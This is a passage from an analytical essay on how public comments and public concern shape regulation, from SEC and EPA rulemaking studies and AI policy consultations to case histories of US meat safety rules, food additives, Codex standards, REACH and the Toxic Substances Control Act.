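Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, tracking changes to the binding text separately from changes to the preamble. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies preparing for a possible court challenge.

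Shapiro found something similar in 12 major rules, on which commenters had raised 708 separate issues. Legal objections drew the longest replies, but agencies agreed with only 14% of them. So the 14 words that go with each legal citation may often come from replies that reject the comment. The marked-up SEC rule shows that some of the wealthy organisations' success was real, but word counts probably exaggerate it.

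### Before the proposal

Firms can also get what they want before the comment period opens. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker looked for signs of this at the SEC and summarised their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* They used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. Agencies usually ask the public specific questions about a proposed rule, and the model matched each letter's answers to those questions. This gave the researchers about 395,000 positions to compare with what the SEC proposed and then decided.

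Firms agreed with the proposal 64% of the time, and retail investors (ordinary people who buy shares) 39%. Some questions are easier to agree with than others, so it is more useful to compare answers to the same question. When answering the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the proposal, and retail investors were 7.1 points less likely.

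The firms' advantage was much smaller later on, at 1.2 points for provisions that the SEC adopted. When the SEC dropped a provision, retail investors were about 7 points more likely than average to have taken the winning side, and firms were 8.8 points less likely. Downing and colleagues suggest that rewriting a proposal is legally risky, so an agency facing strong opposition may find it easier to abandon the provision. Ordinary investors seem to have more influence over whether a provision is adopted than over its content.

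A researcher who looked only at changes after the proposal would therefore have missed most of the firms' advantage. Meetings may account for some of it. Firms that met SEC officials were 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposal. Respondents who had met officials gave 15% of the firms' answers but only 1% of the retail investors'. The study doesn't show that the meetings persuaded anyone, since officials may prefer to meet people whose views they already share. Downing and colleagues don't claim to have proved capture.

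Carpenter and colleagues report that when the Federal Reserve was writing limits on debit card fees, its officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and other large banks, but not with any small bank. The small banks' association asked for a separate, higher rate for its members and didn't get it.

The power to block a proposal helps people who oppose it. People who want stricter AI safety rules need an agency to adopt a rule and get the details right, and the SEC results suggest that the public is weakest at this. Supporters of strict rules might do better when opposing a proposal to weaken an existing one.

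### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups try to make up for a lack of expertise by submitting many comments. They write a letter, ask supporters to sign it, and send the agency thousands of copies. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million comments on its 2017 net neutrality rule, which concerned how internet providers treat traffic, and the EPA received over 4 million on its 2014 plan for power stations. Agencies have found that some mass comments came from bots or used the names of people who never sent them.

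Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, examined 1,049 comment campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA mentioned the campaigns in its replies, but at a lower rate than other comments. Its final rules generally didn't match the changes that commenters of any kind asked for, and they matched the campaigns' requests least. Balla and colleagues think this is because the law requires agencies to answer relevant facts and arguments, and form letters contain few of them.

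Devin Judge-Lord, a political scientist, thinks it would be better to compare what a group's lawyers achieve with and without form letters from its supporters. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, may send an agency a detailed comment from its lawyers and 100,000 form letters. The letters are meant to make the agency take the lawyers seriously, so comparing the two tells us little. The campaign count is also a problem, because 1,049 campaigns in 22 rulemakings is nearly 50 per rule, and most of those were probably parts of two or three larger efforts.

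*Policy Influence*, a chapter of Judge-Lord's doctoral dissertation (2021), made a better comparison because its sample included rules with and without mass campaigns. Research assistants graded how far agencies had met the demands in 6,171 documents, on a scale from −2 to 2. Judge-Lord grouped the organisations into 256 coalitions, counting any organisation that lobbied alone as its own coalition. There was still little evidence that a campaign made a coalition more successful.

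On one EPA rule, 15 environmental groups mobilised nearly 944,000 comments in favour of wider protection for rivers and wetlands, and got some of what they wanted. On another, about measuring fine air pollution, three environmental groups ran no campaign and faced 129 businesses, trade associations and state regulators. Both environmental coalitions received the same score, 1. Campaigns could still be more useful than this suggests if groups start them mainly when they expect to lose.

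Judge-Lord also looked at whether campaigns influence rules indirectly, through elected officials. Members of Congress were more likely to write to an agency about a rule when there was a campaign, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But legislators disproportionately backed coalitions led by business, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, so a campaign can draw in politicians who support the other side.

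Public pressure sometimes keeps members of Congress from interfering with a rule. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed its "Do Not Call" rule against telemarketing in the early 2000s, officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to kill it. Then thousands of supportive comments arrived. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" those members, and the following year Congress passed a law confirming the agency's authority. This is an example of what Culpepper calls noisy politics, on a subject familiar to anyone who has received a telemarketing call. A study of changes between drafts could easily miss such a success, because the campaign worked by stopping people from interfering.

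It isn't clear that agencies defer to powerful politicians. Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on SEC proposals between 2010 and 2022. The SEC did not respond more to committee chairs or members of the majority party, but it did respond more to better comments. But Kinnard measured response by citations, and Love's results show that agencies often cite comments without changing anything.

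### Changes nobody asked for

Studies of which comments succeed may overestimate how much comments matter. Fan and Yao studied EPA rules containing 12,243 proposed duties and found comments on only 684 of them. The EPA revised 69% of the duties that drew five or more commenters, but it also revised 51.5% of the rest, most of which nobody had mentioned. When Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rule, the difference was small enough to be chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed a duty also made no clear difference.

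If agencies rewrite half their duties without prompting, some comments will match a change by chance. But Fan and Yao could read only about a third of the comments on these rules, partly because so many consisted of an attached file and they recovered only a sample of those. Organisations often send their detailed comments as attachments, so some of the changes that nobody seemed to want may have been requested in files Fan and Yao didn't recover.

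Commenters fared better in Shapiro's study. Agencies made some change on 42% of the issues commenters raised and agreed with 38% of requests for substantive changes. Requests for a looser rule succeeded slightly more often than requests for a stricter one (41% versus 35%). That gap is smaller than one would expect if agencies simply did what industry wanted, but the study covered only 12 rules, all important enough to attract political attention.

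The studies disagree about how much comments matter and how large the business advantage is, partly because they measure different things. Carpenter and colleagues mention two earlier studies of SEC rules. One found that the SEC was more likely to cite groups with more resources, while the other found that resources did not help commenters get rules changed. Both findings can be true if agencies cite well-resourced groups out of legal caution.

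Researchers agree more about how much the number of supporters matters. Balla, Judge-Lord and Shapiro used different methods, and each found that having more people say the same thing did little by itself. To change a detail of a rule, hiring an engineer would probably help a group more than collecting another 10,000 signatures.

### Comments on American AI policy

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, is the closest AI equivalent of these studies. They searched the US government's official journal and kept 40 AI consultations, from ten agencies, that had led to some official response, such as guidance or a report. Some were proposed rules and others were requests for information. Tran and colleagues examined what evidence commenters gave the agencies. They could not compare drafts with final texts because many of the consultations have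 not led to a regulation.

The researchers examined Wagner's idea of information capture. They used a language model to find every source cited in 2,664 comments, and compared six kinds of commenter. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources the other groups cited in comments of the same length, relative to business, which is set at 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
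|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |

*Not reliably different from business.

Companies cited less than every other kind of organisation, and websites were their most common type of source, which is evidence against the idea that they overwhelm officials with studies. They also didn't cite their own work unusually often, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups.

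When companies cited their own research articles, 64% of those articles had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. This comparison is based on only 117 citations by companies, and Tran and colleagues treat it as something to investigate further.

This is good evidence against a crude version of information capture, in which companies win by citing many sources. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, because Wagner worried about the volume of information, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. If a company sends 100 pages with 50 citations and a charity sends ten pages with ten, the charity has cited twice as much per page, but the company has given officials ten times as much to read.

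Citations are also a poor measure of technical knowledge. A developer that writes "our tests show that ten days is enough" has cited nothing, and nobody outside the company can check the claim. A published article is much easier to evaluate. Companies may cite less partly because what they know isn't published, and this unpublished information could give them more influence over a rule than citations would.

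Many trade associations speak for the same companies, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of business. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with a firm describing its experience and its association making the legal case. Counting them together would make industry look better prepared than it does in the business row.

The study's main limitation is that it measures the evidence commenters supplied, not their influence. Tran and colleagues say they don't know what effect the citations had on regulators. Regulators may have read a university's 20 references and then done what a company asked for in a meeting. Companies can also reach regulators through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, so regulators could be captured even if the public comments show little sign of it.

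The study also provides little evidence about the general public. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments because they were less than two pages long. Individuals had written 8,327 of the excluded comments, about four-fifths, and most of the others were form letters. They also removed mass campaigns from the remaining comments, including one in which people in the animation industry sent nearly identical letters about AI companies training on their work without permission or payment.

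These exclusions make sense in a study of citations, because a one-paragraph letter rarely has any. But they mean that the table includes only the unusual individuals who wrote at length. The thousands who wrote a paragraph were telling the government that they were worried, not trying to supply evidence, and counting references can't show whether any official noticed their concern.

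## Case histories from food safety

Counting comments misses decisions that an agency makes without asking for comments. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made one of the best-known decisions in American food safety that way in 1994, when it declared that companies could not sell ground beef contaminated with the bacterium E. coli O157:H7. It has never made a similar general rule for Salmonella in raw chicken and turkey, although Salmonella makes far more people ill. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) handles both problems under nearly identical laws, so comparing them may show when public concern can change a rule.

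### How E. coli became illegal in ground beef

American law forbids the sale of "adulterated" meat. Meat is adulterated if it contains an added harmful substance that may make people ill, or enough of a substance that nobody added to make the meat *ordinarily* harmful. For decades the USDA held that bacteria on raw meat did not meet this second test, because people cook meat, which kills the bacteria. A federal appeals court agreed in a 1974 case about Salmonella, remarking that American housewives and cooks "normally are not ignorant or stupid". Michael Taylor, who later ran FSIS, the USDA's meat inspection agency, explained in an interview for Pew Charitable Trusts' *Meat and Poultry Safety Regulations Should Reflect Latest Science* (2019) that this policy made neither the inspectors nor the meat companies responsible for bacteria in raw products.

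Starting in January 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made hundreds of people ill, mostly in Washington State, and killed four children. Hardly anyone in the beef or restaurant business had heard of the strain of E. coli responsible, according to the Dallas Observer's *Slaughterhouse Jive*. Congress held hearings within weeks. Bereaved parents and survivors founded a campaign group, Safe Tables Our Priority, now called Stop Foodborne Illness. Olson's calculation hardly applies to such people, since a parent who has lost a child doesn't compare the cost of a trip to Washington, D.C. with a tiny personal gain from safer beef.

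Taylor had been in the job for six weeks when he addressed the American Meat Institute's annual convention on 29 September 1994 (Food Safety News, *Jack in the Box and the Decline of E. coli*, 2013). He said that FSIS now considered raw ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7 to be adulterated. Patricia Griffin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later said the speech "shocked and outraged the industry", according to Food Safety Tech. In October the USDA announced that it would test 5,000 samples from meat plants and shops and treat any positive result as a violation.

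Seven meat and supermarket organisations sued the USDA on 1 November. They argued that it should have given notice and taken public comment first, that testing was too expensive, that the industry was already doing all it could, and that other bacteria were more dangerous. An industry official quoted in Meatingplace's *Ground Beef Test to Have Day in Court* called the policy "purely a public relations move by a frustrated government agency". The industry had some reason for confidence, because the judge in the case had ruled against the USDA a year earlier over safety labels on meat, as Supermarket News reported.

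This time the judge sided with the USDA. Nowlin (1994) refused to halt the programme in *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy*, holding that the department had only reinterpreted an existing law, which it could do without notice and comment. He also explained that the 1974 reasoning about cooks did not apply, because even a careful cook following ordinary practice could serve a hamburger that killed a child. Many Americans think a hamburger is properly cooked when it is still pink inside, but grinding spreads bacteria from the surface of the meat to the middle, where a pink hamburger may not get hot enough to kill them.

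Taylor's approach gave the industry unusually little to negotiate. Companies could not submit 10,000 pages of comments, because there was no comment period, and they could not argue for a looser threshold, because any positive sample counted. The programme could test only a small fraction of the country's beef, but the USDA hoped that the risk of a positive result would make companies take their own precautions, and Nowlin found evidence that this had begun to happen.

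In this case, public concern influenced whether there was a rule, its direction and its strictness, which are three of the four levels of influence. Officials still chose the samples and the laboratory method. The gain has lasted for more than 30 years, and FSIS has built on it. The agency extended the policy in 1999 to other beef products in which bacteria can get below the surface, and in 2011 to six more groups of E. coli (FSIS, *Salmonella in Not-Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products*, 2023).

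### How the Salmonella limits failed

The outbreak also led to a broader rule in 1996, which did go through notice and comment. Every meat and poultry plant had to identify the points where contamination could occur and write a plan to control it, a method known as hazard analysis and critical control points. FSIS then tested each plant's products for Salmonella to see whether the plan worked. It based the pass mark for each product on the existing national rate of Salmonella, which was 7.5% of samples for ground beef. A plant therefore had to do about as well as the industry as a whole. If it failed three rounds of tests in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant can't legally sell meat without inspection.

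Supreme Beef, a Texas company, failed its first round of tests with Salmonella in 47% of samples and its second with 20.8%. It disputed the second result because its own tests of matching samples had found 7.5%, exactly the limit. When it was failing a third round, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued the same day. It won in the lower court in 2000 and went bankrupt a few months later. The bankruptcy might have ended the case before the appeal, but the National Meat Association joined as a party to defend the industry's victory.

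The appeals court struck down the limits in December 2001. The USDA had relied on a part of the law that covers insanitary conditions inside a plant. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Higginbotham (2001) reasoned that Salmonella might already have been in the beef the company bought, so a failed test didn't prove that the plant was dirty. The court also didn't consider Salmonella an adulterant in itself, since normal cooking destroys it. The USDA had conceded that point, which made its case much harder to win.

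The industry's argument had some merit, because a grinder can't easily clean up meat that arrives contaminated. But a grinder can choose cleaner suppliers, and the limits had put pressure on grinders to do so. *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision* (Glickman, 2000) said the limits had helped cut Salmonella on raw meat and poultry by up to 50% and that virtually all plants met them. Glickman was defending his own department's rule, and the hazard-control plans began at the same time, so the limits may deserve only part of the credit. Senator Tom Harkin proposed a law to restore the USDA's power. PBS Frontline reported that the American Meat Institute opposed it, pointing out that Congress had already rejected the idea twice. The bill did not pass.

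Public concern had therefore led to a rule, a direction and a numerical limit, but the court removed the penalty that made companies take the limit seriously. Companies still had to have a hazard-control plan.

Consumer groups then tried to get Salmonella the same legal status as E. coli. In 2011 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) asked FSIS to ban four antibiotic-resistant strains from ground meat and poultry. FSIS refused three years later. CSPI tried again in 2014 with more evidence, and FSIS refused again after more than three years. In 2020 a law firm representing food poisoning victims asked for a ban on 31 types, and FSIS replied in 2022 that it lacked the data to support such a broad ban. FSIS does treat raw poultry as adulterated after investigators have linked it to an outbreak, when people are already ill.

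By 2021 FSIS had accepted that it needed a new approach, and in August 2024 it proposed one. According to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*, the proposal would have classed raw chicken and turkey as adulterated if they contained more than 10 colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram (a measure of live bacteria) or any detectable amount of the most dangerous types. Plants would also have had to test birds at two points in processing and send the results to FSIS. Officials had already dropped the idea of a limit on birds arriving from farms, partly because small producers said they could not cope with it and partly because the research did not support it.

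FSIS received 7,089 comments, about four-fifths of them from letter-writing campaigns, according to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025). The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, said the proposal would waste food and raise prices, and backed a bill to block government spending on the proposal, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry* (2025). FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025, saying the comments had raised important issues, including its legal authority, the choice of limits and the burden on small companies.

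The comments alone do not explain why the proposal was dropped. The comment period closed on 17 January 2025, three days before a new president with a deregulatory programme took office. The new officials might have dropped the proposal regardless of the comments. But they might also have kept it if the poultry industry had not objected, so the effects of the election and the lobbying are hard to separate.

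### The exception for breaded stuffed chicken

FSIS did declare Salmonella an adulterant in one kind of raw poultry, frozen breaded chicken stuffed with cheese, ham or vegetables. It often looks cooked because the manufacturer heats it just enough to set the breadcrumbs. Outbreaks go back to 1998, and people kept falling ill even after companies improved the labels. In *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024), FSIS set a limit of one colony-forming unit per gram and said it would test the chicken before stuffing.

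FSIS has postponed those tests because the available methods gave false positives, especially at low levels of contamination, as it explained in *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products*. Yet in 2024 it had said that validated methods existed, as Food Safety Magazine pointed out. Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026) asked the department to publish the data it had used to validate one of the test kits.

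False positives are a legitimate concern, since a company that has to divert good chicken loses money without making anyone safer. But without the data, an outsider can't tell whether the problem is serious enough to justify the delay. The public interest prevailed on whether to have a rule, its direction and its strictness, but the rule has stalled over how to measure Salmonella.

In June 2026, FSIS announced a voluntary pilot project for other raw poultry. Plants can measure Salmonella at different stages of processing or add control steps to their safety plans. They can also apply to do less of the required routine sampling, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). More detailed measurement may be a fair exchange for fewer routine samples, but companies can decline it.

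### Why the same agency reached different results

Visibility is the obvious explanation for why the 1993 Jack in the Box outbreak got more political attention than Salmonella. The outbreak killed four children, and the public could blame a single company. Chicken causes an estimated 125,000 Salmonella infections a year and turkey another 43,000, according to NTD's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Rule to Limit Salmonella in Raw Poultry*, but most victims never learn which meal made them ill. Salmonella from all sources kills about 420 Americans a year, roughly a hundred times as many people as died in the 1993 outbreak, so it would have been the higher priority if politicians responded to the number of deaths.

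Visibility is only part of the explanation. The six extra groups of E. coli that FSIS banned in 2011 had caused no outbreak as notorious as the one at Jack in the Box, and few people could have named an outbreak from breaded stuffed chicken. In both cases FSIS could reuse its legal argument from 1994, which depended on whether the bacterium had made people ill, whether a small dose was enough, whether the illness could be serious, and whether ordinary cooking would fail to kill it. The 1993 outbreak had made the first decision politically possible, and FSIS could later rely on that precedent without another disaster.

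The biology matters largely because of that last criterion. Many people order hamburgers medium rare, but hardly anyone wants pink chicken. FSIS cited this difference when it rejected CSPI's petition in 2018, saying the evidence did not show that people choose to undercook poultry. That is a reasonable reading of a law about what is "ordinarily" harmful, but a less convincing description of kitchens, where raw chicken drips on salad and cooks misjudge when the meat is done. Poultry causes 168,000 infections a year, so ordinary handling evidently fails quite often.

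The law can't be the whole explanation either, since part of the apparent legal obstacle is political. The Supreme Beef ruling concerned insanitary conditions in a meat plant, and the USDA had conceded that Salmonella was not an adulterant. The court did not decide whether the department could later treat it as one in poultry, which comes under a separate Act. The 2024 proposal would have let the courts decide this, but FSIS withdrew it first. Congress could also have changed the law at any time since 2001.

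I'd expect cost to matter a good deal too, and the two bacteria differ sharply here.

The strain of E. coli behind the 1993 outbreak turned up in well under 1% of ground beef samples in the testing programme's first years, so banning it affected little of the industry's output. Salmonella was in 7.5% of ground beef when the USDA set its limit, so a ban on any trace of it would have affected much more. In chicken, the bacterium often arrives inside the live bird, where a slaughterhouse can't remove it. A stricter rule would require chicken companies to cook, divert or destroy more meat, so they could be expected to fight it harder.

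Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. Most likely, the outbreak gave officials a reason to act, the habit of eating pink hamburgers gave them a legal argument, and the rarity of E. coli kept the cost bearable. Taylor also mattered, as the kind of political entrepreneur Wilson described, although he already held the relevant office. He acted 20 months after the outbreak, whereas FSIS spent almost three years preparing its poultry proposal and ran out of time.

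### The Jungle and the meat law of 1906

Taylor's declaration relied on the Federal Meat Inspection Act, which grew out of a scandal. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Culpepper, the political scientist behind the theory of quiet politics, told Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’* that about 200 food hygiene bills had failed between 1880 and 1900. He said the book released public anger that had been building for years. His account slightly overstates the deadlock, since Congress passed inspection laws in 1890 and 1891, mainly to help meat exports. President Theodore Roosevelt's investigators confirmed much of what Sinclair had described, and Congress passed the far broader Meat Inspection Act within months of the book's publication.

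Historians disagree about whether the large packers lost. Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that they had long wanted federal inspection. European governments had restricted American meat, and an official stamp would reassure foreign buyers. Inspection would also burden smaller competitors, much as Stigler's theory would predict.

However, the packers fought hard over Senator Albert Beveridge's bill, which would have made them pay for the inspectors and print dates on their cans. Their allies in the House of Representatives removed both requirements, and taxpayers paid for inspection instead, at first $3 million a year. The two accounts are compatible if the packers welcomed a government stamp but objected to paying for it. Their support for inspection in general is weak evidence of what they wanted in 1906, when a scandal had made some kind of law almost unavoidable.

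Public anger ensured that a law would pass and that it would tighten inspection, but had less influence over the terms, which the packers helped rewrite. The law has nonetheless lasted 120 years, and in 1994 it gave Taylor the power to act against E. coli O157:H7, a use nobody in 1906 could have planned.

### Ingredients that companies judge for themselves

American companies need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval before using a new food additive, unless experts generally recognise it as safe for that use. This exemption, known as GRAS, dates from 1958 and makes sense for vinegar or salt. But a company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. More than 70% of American adults worry about dangerous chemicals in food, according to Pew polling that CSPI (2026) cites, and five in six want government and business to do more about chemical safety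 and transparency.

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore abolishing companies' right to decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), as Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Proposed Self-GRAS Rule May Take Ingredients Off the Table* (2026) reported. The agency published its proposal in August 2026. Companies would have to notify the FDA of their GRAS decisions, which would give it a much better picture of what is in the food supply. The FDA says it has sometimes learned of unsafe or unlawful ingredients only after they were on sale or had harmed people, and it gives tara flour as one example.

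The proposed rule is much weaker than the original ambition. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a company could start selling an ingredient before the FDA had finished reviewing the notice. Failing to send a notice would not in itself make the food illegal, though the FDA might examine the ingredient sooner. For ingredients already on sale, a company could file a short form without explaining why it considers them safe. The main duty would begin almost 20 months after a final rule is published.

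Industry pressure is one possible reason for this, but the FDA also says it has no legal authority to require advance approval, and Kennedy has asked Congress for more power. Even the milder version may not survive the significant legal challenge that Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts. Beach's (2026) *Health department announces plans for GRAS substances and ultra-processed foods* reports that CSPI called the proposal an important step with a major gap, while the food policy director of Consumer Reports said it lacked substance.

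So far, public concern has put the issue on the agenda and pushed policy towards more disclosure. It has done little to make the rules stricter, and companies would still make the first judgement about safety under the proposal. It is too early to know whether the gain will last, because comments remain open until 9 December 2026 and the FDA has not yet written a final rule.

### Delegates and votes at Codex Alimentarius

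The Codex Alimentarius Commission is an international body that the United Nations' food and health agencies set up in 1963 to write food standards. Governments don't have to adopt these standards. But under World Trade Organization rules, food safety measures that follow them are presumed to comply with trade law, while a country with stricter measures may have to justify them scientifically. Harmonised standards give companies in Europe a similar advantage.

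*Cracking the Codex* (1993), by Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang, has the best-known count of who attends Codex meetings. It counted roughly 660 industry representatives and 26 from public interest groups at meetings between 1989 and 1991, a ratio of about 25 to one. Many of the industry representatives sat in national delegations. Olson would predict this imbalance, though only governments can vote. The figures predate the World Trade Organization, which made Codex standards matter more and gave everyone a stronger reason to attend.

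Those governments can be deeply divided, as they were in July 2012 over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. The United States wanted Codex to set limits for the drug's residues in meat, which would make it harder for other countries to refuse American pork. The European Union and China, which banned the drug, were opposed. Codex usually decides by consensus, but this time it held a secret ballot and adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

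The argument was partly about science. An expert committee had calculated a safe daily intake from a trial of the drug's effects on the heart in six healthy men, and the European Food Safety Authority had objected that this was too few. The argument was also about whether farmers should give animals drugs just to make them grow differently, a question that residue studies cannot settle. European consumers disliked the practice, and their governments defended that view until the final vote.

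Public concern therefore shaped European law and the position European governments took abroad, but it did not stop the international limits or determine their level. The European Union and China kept their bans anyway. Several large American pork companies later stopped using ractopamine so they could sell to China, which gave opponents of the limits some of what they wanted.

### The trouble with famous cases

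Like Trumbull's case histories, these cases can't show how often the public wins. Suppose 50 food scandals occur, five lead to new laws, and historians write books about those five. A reader of the books would conclude that scandals nearly always lead to new laws, when nine out of ten don't. About 200 bills failed before *The Jungle*, and many such attempts never become case histories.

Comparing E. coli with Salmonella reduces this problem because it includes a failure by the same agency, but some bias remains because the pair is well known for its differing outcomes. A better study would list every outbreak above a certain size, including forgotten ones, and check which led to a rule change within, say, five years. It would also need to look for rules that officials tightened without any outbreak, since people rarely write books or anniversary articles about a limit lowered because of a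 scientist's memo.

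## Case histories from chemicals regulation

Chemicals may take decades to make people ill, whereas food poisoning does so within days, and people harmed by a chemical can seldom say which product was responsible. Chemicals laws therefore depend less on outbreaks than on who must produce the evidence of danger. European law has required companies to produce it since 2006, while American law left most of that work to the EPA.

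### REACH and "no data, no market"

Older European law treated chemicals differently according to their age. A company had to test any chemical that came on the market after September 1981 once its volume reached 10 kilograms a year. About 100,000 older chemicals, which made up more than 99% of the volume on sale, could stay on the market untested unless officials found a problem. Officials had picked only about 140 of them for detailed assessment by February 2001, when the European Commission published a white paper proposing to treat old and new chemicals alike.

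The law that followed, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), passed in December 2006. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year has to register it by submitting a file of safety data, called a dossier. The company can't sell the chemical without one, hence the slogan "no data, no market". The amount of data required depends on the tonnage.

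| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data the company owes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties such as flammability. Basic toxicity tests for new chemicals, and for older ones that show signs of danger |
| 10 to 100 | Also a 28-day animal study, a first check for harm to reproduction, and a safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day animal study and a study of harm to unborn young |
| Over 1,000 | Also longer studies of reproduction and the environment, and sometimes of cancer |

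Chemicals regulation uses tonnage as a stand-in for risk, much as the EU AI Act uses the amount of training computation. Officials can check tonnage easily, but a chemical's properties don't change when a company's volume rises from 9 tonnes to 11.

The Commission published a draft in May 2003 and received more than 6,000 comments. The German industry federation had already circulated a consultants' forecast that the reform could cost Germany 2.35 million jobs in the worst case. That September, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder jointly warned the Commission about the damage to European industry. The formal proposal in October no longer required companies to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, or to write safety reports for chemicals below 10 tonnes. The Commission estimated that the changes cut the direct cost to industry from €12.6 billion to €2.3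 billion. Parliament and the member states later dropped most toxicity tests for older chemicals in the lowest tonnage band, which held more than half of the 30,000 chemicals they expected companies to register. Job losses on anything like the scale of the German forecast did not occur, although the law that passed was much cheaper than the one the consultants had studied.

Campaigners succeeded in keeping the principle that companies must supply safety data on their chemicals in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. In 2004 the conservation group WWF had helped interest politicians in the issue by testing the blood of 14 European ministers and finding dozens of industrial chemicals. REACH also gives shoppers the right to ask whether a product contains any chemical on an official list of the most dangerous ones, and the seller must answer within 45 days.

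Campaigners won about half of what they wanted on replacing certain hazardous chemicals. Parliament voted in 2005 to allow their use only where no safer alternative existed. The final law applies that restriction only to chemicals that have no known safe dose or that build up in the environment. A company may keep using the others if it shows that it adequately controls the risk.

Much of the detail went into guidance. The Commission's chemicals bureau organised the drafting before the new European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) was ready to take over, and hired consortia that included Cefic, the industry's main European association, to write parts of the text. One dispute was over how to turn an animal study into a safe dose for people. Suppose rats can take 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day without harm. The official guidance divides that dose by 4 because rats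 are smaller than people, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, and by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 1 milligram. ECETOC, a research body funded by chemical companies, preferred to divide by 4 and then by 5, which gives 5 milligrams. Both results are legal, but ECETOC's allows five times as much exposure.

Officials kept their larger safety factors, though a company may use smaller ones if it can justify them. ECETOC had more success on the other half of the calculation, the amount people are exposed to, because the guidance recommends a tool that ECETOC built. Industry experts were well placed to build it because they knew how factories used the chemicals, but it lets a company judge its own chemical with its own industry's model.

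Many companies then submitted poor dossiers. In 2018 ECHA checked 286 and found important safety information missing from 211. ECHA targets suspicious dossiers, so that rate exaggerates the problem, but Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes more broadly and found that roughly a third broke the rules. ECHA had issued registration numbers after checking only that companies had filled in every part of the form. Despite the principle of "no data, no market", companies could keep selling their chemicals while ECHA spent years asking for the missing tests. The law originally required ECHA to check only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised this to 20% in 2020.

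The Commission also promised a wider revision in 2020. It considered registering some polymers and lowering the permitted exposure to each chemical, because people come into contact with many at once. The revision has been repeatedly delayed, and The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported in August that nobody expected major changes soon. Industry failed to stop REACH in 2006, but it has much more easily resisted the attempt to strengthen it, which few voters have heard of.

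### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the government. It let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without testing. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but didn't have to test it first. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests, or that companies made a great deal of it and many people were exposed.

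In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave enough protection. The court took this to mean that the agency had to assess the costs and benefits of milder options before it could choose a ban.

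The judges also thought the bans cost too much. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than twice as many Americans over 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. Their objection was reasonable for pipe, since agencies rarely impose costs of $43 million or more to save one life. The court's demand that the EPA analyse one alternative after another did more lasting damage, because it applied to every chemical. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the Act until after Congress changed the law in 2016.

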